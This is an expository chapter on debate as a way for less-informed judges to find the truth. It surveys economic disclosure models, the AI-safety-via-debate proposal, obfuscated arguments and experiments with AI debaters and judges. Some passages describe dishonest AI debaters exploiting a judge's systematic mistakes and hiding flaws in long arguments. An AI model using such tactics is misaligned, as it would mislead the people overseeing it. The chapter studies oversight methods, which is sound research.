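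A naive council takes what it hears at face value. If the leak is 7 and Ben proves that it is at most 8, this council guesses the middle of the range, 4. Ana wants the leak to look large, so she proves that it is at least 7, and the guess rises to 7.5. Ben then gains by proving that it is at most 7, which gives the council the right answer. Ana has a reason to correct any guess that is too low, and Ben has a reason to correct any that is too high. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for background knowledge and shrewdness.

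Having two debaters doesn't guarantee that the truth will come out. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state in *Competition in Persuasion* that, whatever the truth is, somebody must want people to know it. If Ana and Ben both own houses below a dam, and news of a leak would ruin the houses' value, both may keep quiet about it, however much they disagree about everything else.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe two rivals who reveal less than they would if they cooperated. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if they think the drug will probably work. Each company can let patients find out whether its drug will work for them, or stay silent. The table shows the share of patients who buy from each company.

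| | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Whatever B does, A sells more by staying silent, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and each sells to 25 percent, although each would sell to 34 percent if both revealed the facts about their own drugs. The problem goes away if each company can also reveal facts about the other's drug, because each would willingly expose its rival's failures. A debate is more informative when the debaters can bring evidence about the other side's case as well as their own.

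### When evidence costs money

Proving something often takes time and money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that when it does, an opposing advocate can leave the judge worse off. Their debaters can't lie either, but a debater might have no evidence, so silence doesn't prove that a debater is hiding something.

Suppose Ana has a report that puts the chance of a leak at 60 percent, and the council will settle on 50 percent if she doesn't publish it. Publishing gains her 10 points, so she publishes if the money it costs is worth 8 points to her. Now suppose Ben may have evidence too. Ana believes the 60 percent figure, so she expects Ben's evidence, on average, to move a council that hasn't seen her report toward 60, perhaps to 53. Publishing would then gain her only 7 points, so she keeps the report to herself. The council gains whatever Ben reveals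 but loses Ana's report, and it may end up knowing less than it would have without Ben.

The effect reverses when debaters are penalized for hiding evidence. In 2015, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Under such penalties, each debater discloses more when the other does, and Kartik and colleagues find that an additional advocate always helps the judge. A court that wants to benefit from opposing lawyers therefore has good reason to punish them for withholding documents.

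Botelho describes an earlier model, by the economists Froeb and Kobayashi, in which the cost of gathering evidence helps the jury find the truth. Ana and Ben dispute how often a coin lands heads. Both pay for every flip, but Ana reports only heads and Ben only tails. The jury is prejudiced and naively thinks it is seeing a fair sample, yet it reaches the right answer, roughly because the truth is cheaper to support. If the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, Ana needs an average of 1.33 flips to get a head and Ben needs four to get a tail. If both keep flipping until another flip isn't worth the price, Ana ends up with three heads for each of Ben's tails, and the jury arrives at the correct 75 percent.

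This result depends on each flip costing both sides the same. If Ben's flips cost half as much as Ana's, the same reasoning leads the jury to 60 percent. Farmer and Pecorino also changed the form of the jury's prejudice in this model and found that hearing both sides could then make the prejudice worse.

Real advocates argue about what the evidence means as well as what it is. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court where each side chooses an interpretation and the court can't always tell which fits the evidence better. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win, but the side that chose it gains more if it does. The resulting decisions favor the side whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. Wilf made a similar complaint about the Rootclaim judges. In the model, the bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing interpretations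 or gets more evidence.

### A judge with time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked what rules a judge should set when there isn't time to hear everything. In their model, the debaters know all the facts and can't lie, but the judge can hear only two arguments.

In the dam example, five engineers each inspected the dam on a different weekday and found either that it leaks or that it is sound. The right answer is whatever at least three engineers found. Ana can cite only days when the engineer found a leak, and Ben can cite only the other days. There are 32 possible combinations of findings, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead the judge to the wrong answer.

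If only Ana speaks, and wins by citing any two days, the judge is wrong in the 10 combinations where exactly two engineers found a leak. The judge can do better by requiring two days from the same part of the week, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday and Friday. Any three days include such a pair, so Ana never loses when she is right. She wins wrongly in only 4 combinations, where exactly two engineers found a leak and both days are in the same part of the week.

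The best rule lets Ben reply to Ana, but only certain replies count:

| If Ana cites | Ben wins only if he can cite |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If the engineers found leaks on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, Ana cites Monday. Ben can't answer with Tuesday, so she wins, as she should. If they found leaks only on Monday and Wednesday, Ben can answer Monday with Tuesday, or Wednesday with Thursday, and Ana rightly loses. The rule fails in three combinations. Ana wrongly wins if they found leaks only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday. She wrongly loses if they found leaks only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

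| Format | Wrong answers in 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| Ana cites any two days | 10 |
| Ana cites two days from the same part of the week | 4 |
| Ana and Ben each cite one day at the same time | 5 |
| Ana cites one day and Ben replies with one | 3 |

(For simultaneous arguments, the 5 is an average. Under the best rule, ten combinations leave each side with an even chance of winning.)

Under the winning rule, Ana wins if she cites Monday and Ben answers with Wednesday, and also if she cites Wednesday and he answers with Monday, although the inspections are equally good evidence. This odd rule makes sense because the judge also learns from what Ben leaves out. If he answers Monday with Wednesday, he probably couldn't cite Tuesday because that day's engineer found a leak too.

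People may already listen to debates this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing about which of two television channels was better, using an expert's report for each weekday. The opponent had quoted Tuesday's report. The students could reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favored their side, and 69 percent thought Wednesday's was the better reply. They seem to have felt that skipping Wednesday would look like an admission that its report favored the opponent.

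A judge who keeps a flow also draws conclusions from what a debater leaves out, but has less reason to, because a debater may run out of time, whereas Ben always has time for the required reply in this model.

Few judges could remember the table of permitted replies, and ordinary language can express only simpler rules. If Ben only has to answer with a day from the same part of the week, the judge is wrong in 7 combinations, compared with 4 when Ana speaks alone under a rule that is just as easy to state. So a judge who has time for only two arguments may do better to hear both from one side.

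Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that never fails but breaks their restrictions. Ana must name three days on which she says the engineers found a leak, and Ben wins if he can show that they found the dam sound on one of those days. If Ana is right, she can name three such days and Ben has no answer. If she is wrong, at least one of her three claims is false, and Ben can point to it. The judge needs to see only one report, because Ben has every reason to pick one that disproves a claim, if there is one.

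### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using this kind of challenge to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

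A dispute over a sum shows how competition between advocates could bring out the truth. A town council wants to know how much water the town's 1,024 homes used in total, but the judge has time to read only one meter. Ana states a total, and Ben says it is wrong.

1. Ana gives separate totals for the first 512 homes and the last 512. The judge checks that they add up to her original total.
2. If that total was wrong, at least one of the new ones is wrong too. Ben says which.
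3. Ana splits that group into two groups of 256, and they continue in the same way.
4. After ten rounds they disagree about a single home, and the judge reads its meter.

If Ana's total was right, she can answer every challenge truthfully, and the last meter will match her figure. If it was wrong, Ben can trace the error to a home where her figure is false. A million homes would take 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. In that case, the judge's last step is to check whether one number is prime.

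In their travel example, Alice tells a traveler to go to Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveler might have felt sure of Bali, then of Alaska, then of Bali again. The debate should therefore end when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the verdict, which may be well after the judge first feels certain. Alice and Bob also never discuss the beaches or the cost of the flights. They follow only one of the many possible lines of argument, and a debater who abandons it ("Wait, no...Hawaii!") loses.

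### Why two debaters can prove more than one adviser

Irving and colleagues use classes of problems from computer science to describe how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They treat the judge as a program whose running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

Working alone, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P. With one adviser who supplies a written proof, the judge can answer those in NP, where a solution is quick to check once found, as with a completed sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

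Board games show how a second debater helps. To prove that White can win from some position, a single adviser has to give White's answer to every move Black could make on every turn. If Black has 10 choices on each of 10 turns, the proof must cover 10 billion games. Two debaters can instead play a single game. If White has a winning strategy and follows it, White wins whatever Black tries, and a judge who knows only the rules can see the result. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats such a game as a debate about who wins it.

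In symbols, White can win if:

*there is a move x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a move x₂ such that, for every reply y₂, … White has won*

In a debate over whether there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂, and so on, one debater chooses the x's and the other chooses the y's. A single adviser who writes one proof can supply an x₁ but has nobody to choose the y's. Each additional exchange lets the judge settle questions with one more layer of "there is" and "for every."

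The mathematical result assumes that both debaters play perfectly. If White misses the winning move, White loses a winning position and the judge reaches the wrong answer. Computer scientists have also known since about 1990 that a judge can verify anything in PSPACE without competition, by putting random questions to one adviser with unlimited computing power. This is a little like the shrewd council, which could learn the truth from Ben without Ana's help.

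### The digit test of 2018

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that could see only a few pixels. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when given six random pixels from the digit, and 48.2 percent when given four. In the debates, two other programs saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won for 88.9 percent of the images with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four.

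The test was quite hard on the honest debater, because the liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image and got credit if any of them worked. But the liar had to name one digit at the start of each debate and stick to it. In another version, the judge could choose any of the ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose wrong. The honest debater's success rate then fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. Making debaters commit to a claim before they see how the debate goes seems important.

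In other ways the test was easy. Neither debater could show the judge a false pixel, just as the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model can't present false facts, and the judge never had to follow an argument in words. The debaters also planned each move by testing thousands of possible continuations on the judge itself. The experiment showed that honesty can be the better strategy in a simple game, but not whether the same is true of arguments between people.

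### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the dispute over the meters, Ben has to know which half of Ana's total is wrong. But in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported trials in which human debaters lacked this kind of knowledge. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many plausible steps, and the honest debater knew that some step was wrong, because the conclusion was false, but couldn't say which one. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, because they may not know where the error is either.

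For example, someone multiplies two secret primes of similar size to make a 600-digit number, and Ana claims that no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Ben knows that she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Ana then splits the range in two and says that neither half contains a divisor. One of them does, but Ben can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number, which may be far beyond him. If Ana keeps halving the range and Ben guesses each time, he has to guess right about a thousand times in a row to reach the divisor.

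Ben could win this debate by explaining the fast test to the judge, but on many questions he would have no such shortcut. The example doesn't contradict the result about PSPACE, because a perfect player has unlimited computing power and could factor the number. Real debaters have limited computing power, and pointing to the flaw may be as hard for them as solving the whole problem.

An honest opponent won't find a flaw in a long argument that is correct or in one that is obfuscated, so a judge who accepts every argument that nobody can fault will accept the obfuscated ones. The judge could instead reject long arguments unless somebody can confirm every step, but that would exclude many correct ones, and debate would then add little to what the judge could have checked alone.

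### Replies to the objection

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theoretical work that followed. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published one reply, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. In it, debaters with limited computing power try to convince a judge with even less. The honest debater needs only somewhat more computation than doing the task itself.

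This is possible because the task must be a step-by-step procedure that both debaters can run. Suppose the council has a 10,000-step method for estimating a leak, and some steps require a person to judge whether a photograph shows a crack. Ana runs the method and reports her results. Ben runs it too, so he knows the first step where their results differ, and the judge looks at the photograph for that step. Ana can't obfuscate because she has to follow the method and can't invent her own argument.

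The assumption excludes many cases. Nobody has a written procedure for judging whether a war was avoidable, for example, and if an AI system reached a good answer through something more like intuition, as it may, Ben would have nothing to rerun.

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for cases where the debater can't find the error. Ana, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Ben, the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of having to say which are false. Ana then chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process for that claim. If her argument contains an error that neither of them can find, Ben can spread his doubt over all the smaller claims. Ana doesn't know where the error is, so she can't show that his estimate for any one claim is wrong.

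An honest prover needs a stable argument to win, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A long chain of steps usually isn't stable. If 1,000 independent steps must all be true and each is 99.9 percent likely, the conclusion is 37 percent likely. If Ben lowers the probability of each step to 99 percent, the conclusion's probability drops to about 1 in 23,000, and Ana has to win an argument about whether 99 percent is too low. She would do better with several separate lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough. But some true conclusions may have no stable argument, and an honest prover could lose when defending them.

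Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2026 how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) of the debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For the problems that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The dispute over the meters is similar, since doubling the number of homes adds only one round. This keeps the judge's workload small, but the result assumes that the debaters know where to direct the judge, so it doesn't answer Barnes and Christiano.

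### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that doubly-efficient debate also treats the human's judgments as correct by definition. In their own model, a person questions a single AI system and sometimes gets a check wrong. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the judge of the water meters gets each of the ten additions and the final reading right 99 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent.

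Random mistakes are hard to exploit, but Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater can win if the judge's mistakes are systematic. A judge might always misjudge one kind of step in every hundred, perhaps because it involves a confusing percentage. This will seldom matter if the debaters don't know about it, but a debater who has learned it can try to steer every debate toward such a step. A system trained on thousands of verdicts from the same judge has a good chance to learn where that judge goes wrong.

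Voudouris and colleagues suggest that varied juries may reduce the risk, because people with different backgrounds make different mistakes. Suppose each juror is wrong about 1 step in 100, independently of the others. A majority of three jurors would be wrong about 3 steps in 10,000, and a majority of nine about 1 in 80 million. A debater who could search 10,000 possible steps would probably find one that fools the three, but almost certainly not one that fools the nine. But if the jurors all make the same mistakes, adding more of them doesn't help. Carro and colleagues tested the idea on people and found that a weighted vote raised juries' accuracy from 46 to 65 percent, but panels of weaker AI models showed no clear improvement.

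### How real debates differ from the models

The models make different assumptions, but most of them need roughly the same conditions. School and televised debates meet only some of these:

| Condition | School and university debates | Televised and staged debates |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the truth is, a debater gains by revealing it | Usually, because only one side can win | Not when both sides want to avoid a subject |
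| Debaters can't forge evidence, or the opponent can expose it | Partly in American formats, hardly at all in British Parliamentary | Rarely before the debate ends |
| Both debaters know the facts and have similar resources | Equal speaking time, but often little knowledge | Varies widely |
| The dispute narrows to something the judge can check | No | Rarely |
| The verdict depends on that check | No, it depends on the arguments in the round | No, people vote however they like |

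School debate differs most from Irving and colleagues' proposal in how it treats refuted claims. In their debates, a debater can win by exposing one flaw, however many other points the opponent made. Under this rule, Ana could have won the round that Ben won on the herons by choosing his claim that the town couldn't afford a new dam and showing the judge the state grant. Making 32 claims in eight minutes would be a bad strategy, because each claim would give the opponent another chance to find a mistake.

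The proposal also lets both debaters give the same answer if they think it is right, whereas a school tournament assigns them opposing sides. Assigned sides do no harm in the water-meter dispute, because a debater with the wrong total loses anyway, but they are riskier in a contest where a debater can lose by leaving an argument unanswered.

Televised debates often lack the conflict of interest that Milgrom and Roberts's result depends on. If Ana and Ben are running for mayor and both plan to raise water rates after the election, neither has much reason to mention it, so even a fierce debate may not reveal it to viewers. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out the other side's information with useless messages, as a Gish gallop does.

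The Rootclaim debate came much closer to the models, but the disagreement never narrowed to one decisive step because it was largely about how much weight to give many separate clues. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own proposal. A debater can summarize the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts are simply added together, like water meter readings, but the researchers don't know whether it works in general.

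## Experiments with informed debaters and less informed judges

Mathematical models can assume that debaters play well and that the judge checks the last step correctly. To see how real judges do, researchers stage debates on questions whose answers they already know and count how many verdicts are right. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a question with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.
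2. Two debaters, who may be people or AI systems, defend opposite answers. They have read something the judge hasn't, or they are more capable than the judge.
3. The judge reads the debate and chooses an answer, often with a level of confidence.
4. The researchers compare judge accuracy with that of judges who had no help, or who had a consultant.

In consultancy, one consultant argues for an answer without an opponent. In most experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. To do better, a judge has to recognize some of the bad advice or already know some of the answers.

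### Stories the judge hasn't read

Most of the early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about short stories, mainly science fiction. Nobody can answer these from general knowledge, and most people who had only 45 seconds with a story got them wrong.

The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) showed people one argument for each of two answers and found that the arguments didn't help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added replies. One question was about an alien ship that wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed, either to its masters or to bounty hunters. A writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters, and another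 writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Judges had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8 percent of the time without the arguments and 72.2 percent with the arguments and replies, a difference that could easily be chance.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge. Their debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could read all of it and show the judge short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. They also needed fewer rounds with debate, 2.7 on average compared with 4, and saw only 3.5 percent of the story.

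The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had not gotten the key evidence from the consultant, evidence an opponent would have had every reason to quote. In 46 percent of the debates that ended in a mistake, the debater with the right answer had overlooked helpful evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round.

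Debate had no advantage when GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 repeated its quotes and was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it defended the right one (74 percent).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by using a newer model, having it write 16 versions of each argument, and having another model pick the most persuasive one. The table shows judge accuracy, in percent, in both studies.

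| Debaters and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80 | 78 |
| AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| AI debaters, AI judge (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. The judges were at least 75 percent sure of their answer on about two-thirds of the questions, and they got 94 percent of those right. Surprisingly, letting them question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

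Still, an AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5 percent, well above 76. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied how much of debate's benefit depends on hiding the text. They tested AI debaters and judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, and debate beat consultancy throughout. On tasks with a hidden article, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than without help, but every judge did best when it could read the article. On text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped one mid-level judge slightly and made no clear difference to another. The weakest judge did worse with debate than alone, and so did the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters.

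Much of the improvement in the story experiments probably came from debaters finding the relevant quotes. That helps a council member who has no time to read a 2,000-page engineering report, but the experiments don't show that debate would help her reason about the report if she had read it.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges are more likely to have prior opinions about vaccines and masks than about an invented alien ship. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of those views. The judges decided whether specific statements were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. A general view doesn't settle such questions, since someone who strongly believes in masks may reject this claim even though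 it is correct.

The judges gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and answered again. They could question the AI systems, which had sources to cite. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the three rounds.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
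| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges, who already sided with the scientists, and by about 5 points among skeptical ones. Debate improved both groups by about 7 points, but the gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultants made them worse.

The consultancies show how easily one-sided advice misleads people. Across all judges, people ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84 percent of the sessions where it was right and 63 percent of those where it was wrong. This is a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, so an outsider who was 50 percent confident that a consultant was right should move to only about 57 percent after learning that it had convinced somebody. A verdict that is right 70 percent of the time has a ratio of 2.3 if judges are equally good at recognizing true and false claims.

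Debate mainly helped mainstream judges keep right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 percent of debates, compared with 23 percent of consultancies. Judges were overconfident after both, though less so after debate. The same 68 people supplied all 896 sessions, so the sessions are not fully independent evidence.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have only weak opinions, such as exascale computers and molecules that are mirror images of natural ones. For each subject they wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government funded early research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the false statement.

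The 507 participants first chose a statement and rated their confidence. In the basic version, they then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The debaters had no special document. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change.

The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically reliable but slightly exaggerated. People guessing between two statements should be right half the time, and the debate group started below that. If some of that was bad luck, their accuracy would probably have risen the second time whatever they read. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and 53 right answers out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing.

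Results from another group make the finding more convincing. These people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with each other, and their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after reading alone. That improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but unusually low starting accuracy can't explain it. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different statement on the same subject after the debate. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before and 58.4 percent after, so what they learned may have carried over, though this result could be due to chance.

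Combining several judges' answers worked best. Accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent with votes weighted in proportion to each judge's confidence, and from 43.1 to 62.5 percent with simple majority votes. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before people talked and 62.2 percent afterward.

A majority vote exaggerates whichever way individual judges lean, so a larger gain from voting doesn't mean that the judges learned more. If three independent judges are each right 45 percent of the time, their majority is right only 43 percent of the time. If a debate raises each of them to 60 percent, the majority reaches 65 percent, a gain of 22 points compared with 15 for each judge. Voting is therefore a good way to use a debate only when the debate helps most judges rather than misleading them.

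### AI judges

People are slow and expensive judges, so researchers would like AI systems to do some of the judging. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges playing the role of particular kinds of people were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges and 69.8 percent for AI judges without a role.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results. The table shows how several AI judges did before and after reading the same kind of debates that had helped people.

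| AI judge | Right before, % | Right after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the large loss for Gemma, a small model, were statistically reliable. Most of the other models already answered nearly all the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could fix few errors and could still introduce new ones.

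To make the test harder, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a general belief about the subject, which was false half the time. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent and GPT-4o's from 54 to 61, while three other judges showed no reliable change. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to give that view up if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its view may have misunderstood the debate or may just have been following the first instruction.

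In panels of three copies of the same AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time during discussion, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18 percent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. When the panel mixed different models and personalities, lone judges with wrong answers were more likely to switch than those with right answers. Moshman and Geil's students mostly avoided giving up right answers when they discussed the card puzzle. A student with the right answer to the puzzle could demonstrate it, which is harder to do for a claim about American aviation policy.

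In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles with colored grids, on which an AI judge can check a demonstration. One AI system, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its solution. Another copy of the system, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see everything the debaters saw, then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges heard only from the proposer.

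The researchers scored judges separately on how well they recognized correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the two scores so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' explanations to see whether a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem or only repeated what it had heard.

| Debaters → judge | Task | Points gained by adding a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
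|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it was still reliable. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less when there was a critic, and only reported that the critic disagreed.

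The critics helped mostly by exposing wrong solutions. A critic could give an input that made the program fail, and the judge could work out what the program would do with it. Replacing the critic with a second proposer didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit didn't come just from having more to read.

In all five pairings, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so these few results can't show whether one matters more than the other. Both may reflect the general ability of the models. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics' own, so a user who trusted the critic could have skipped the judge and done about as well. A judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no instructions to mislead anyone.

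### Why the results differ

Debate seems to help most when the judge lacks a fact that a debater can supply in a form the judge can trust. It didn't help the judges in the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, who could look at the story themselves. It helped a great deal in Khan and colleagues' study, where the judges couldn't see the story but had software that confirmed each quote. Khan and colleagues admit that without this software, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Their debaters were therefore a little like the advocates in Milgrom and Roberts's model, who can hide facts but can't falsify them.

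A genuine quote can still mislead. In a sample debate from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two debaters disagree about why a family is traveling through space, and both use real quotes that prove little. One says the family are missionaries and quotes a character who plans to have lots of babies. The other says they want to make money and quotes a grandfather boasting about the hundred million dollars he already has.

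The comparison with consultancy also depends on who chooses the sides. An adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is unusually bad, so it isn't very impressive for debate to beat one. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant about hard questions did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

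Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study included a consultant that tried to pick the right answer and then argued for its choice. On the hidden-article tasks it chose correctly 88 percent of the time, and its judges were more accurate overall than the judges of debates. But they believed it almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The judges of debates were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though they accepted right ones somewhat less often.

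Whether a judge does better with a lone adviser or with an adviser and an opponent depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose a judge who hears only the adviser accepts 95 percent of the adviser's right answers and rejects 15 percent of the wrong ones. With an opponent arguing against the adviser, the judge accepts 88 percent of the right answers and rejects 50 percent of the wrong ones. The table shows how many of 100 questions the judge gets right in each case.

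| | Adviser right 88 times in 100 | Adviser right 60 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 85 | 63 |
| Adviser with an opponent | 83 | 73 |

Adding an opponent makes results slightly worse when the adviser is reliable but helps a lot when the adviser isn't. It is also worthwhile if wrong answers do much more damage than delays. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, proposers always defended their own solutions, so an artificially bad adviser can't explain the gains from adding a critic.

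Debate offers little to a judge who knows as much as the debaters, or who knows far too little to follow their arguments. This fits the results for Kenton and colleagues' weakest and strongest judges, and Carro and colleagues suggest that it may fit their judges too. It doesn't explain everything, since the people in Carro and colleagues' study presumably knew much less than the debaters and still benefited. People may be better than small AI models at following an argument about an unfamiliar subject.

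In Goldman's terms, a judge who runs the critic's test on the program has direct justification for rejecting it. If the judge treats the criticism as testimony instead, they know only that two speakers disagree, and are in the same position as the jurors who came to doubt both experts.

### What the replies add

The experiments have found very little benefit from additional exchanges, which in theory let a judge settle harder questions. The replies in Parrish and colleagues' second study didn't help. Judges in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study did about as well after one round as after three. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the opening statements, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict at least 94 percent of the time.

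Arnesen and colleagues tested this another way, by having two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's work and then giving both cases to one judge. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Most of debate's benefit in that experiment therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, and a smaller part came from the debaters responding to each other.

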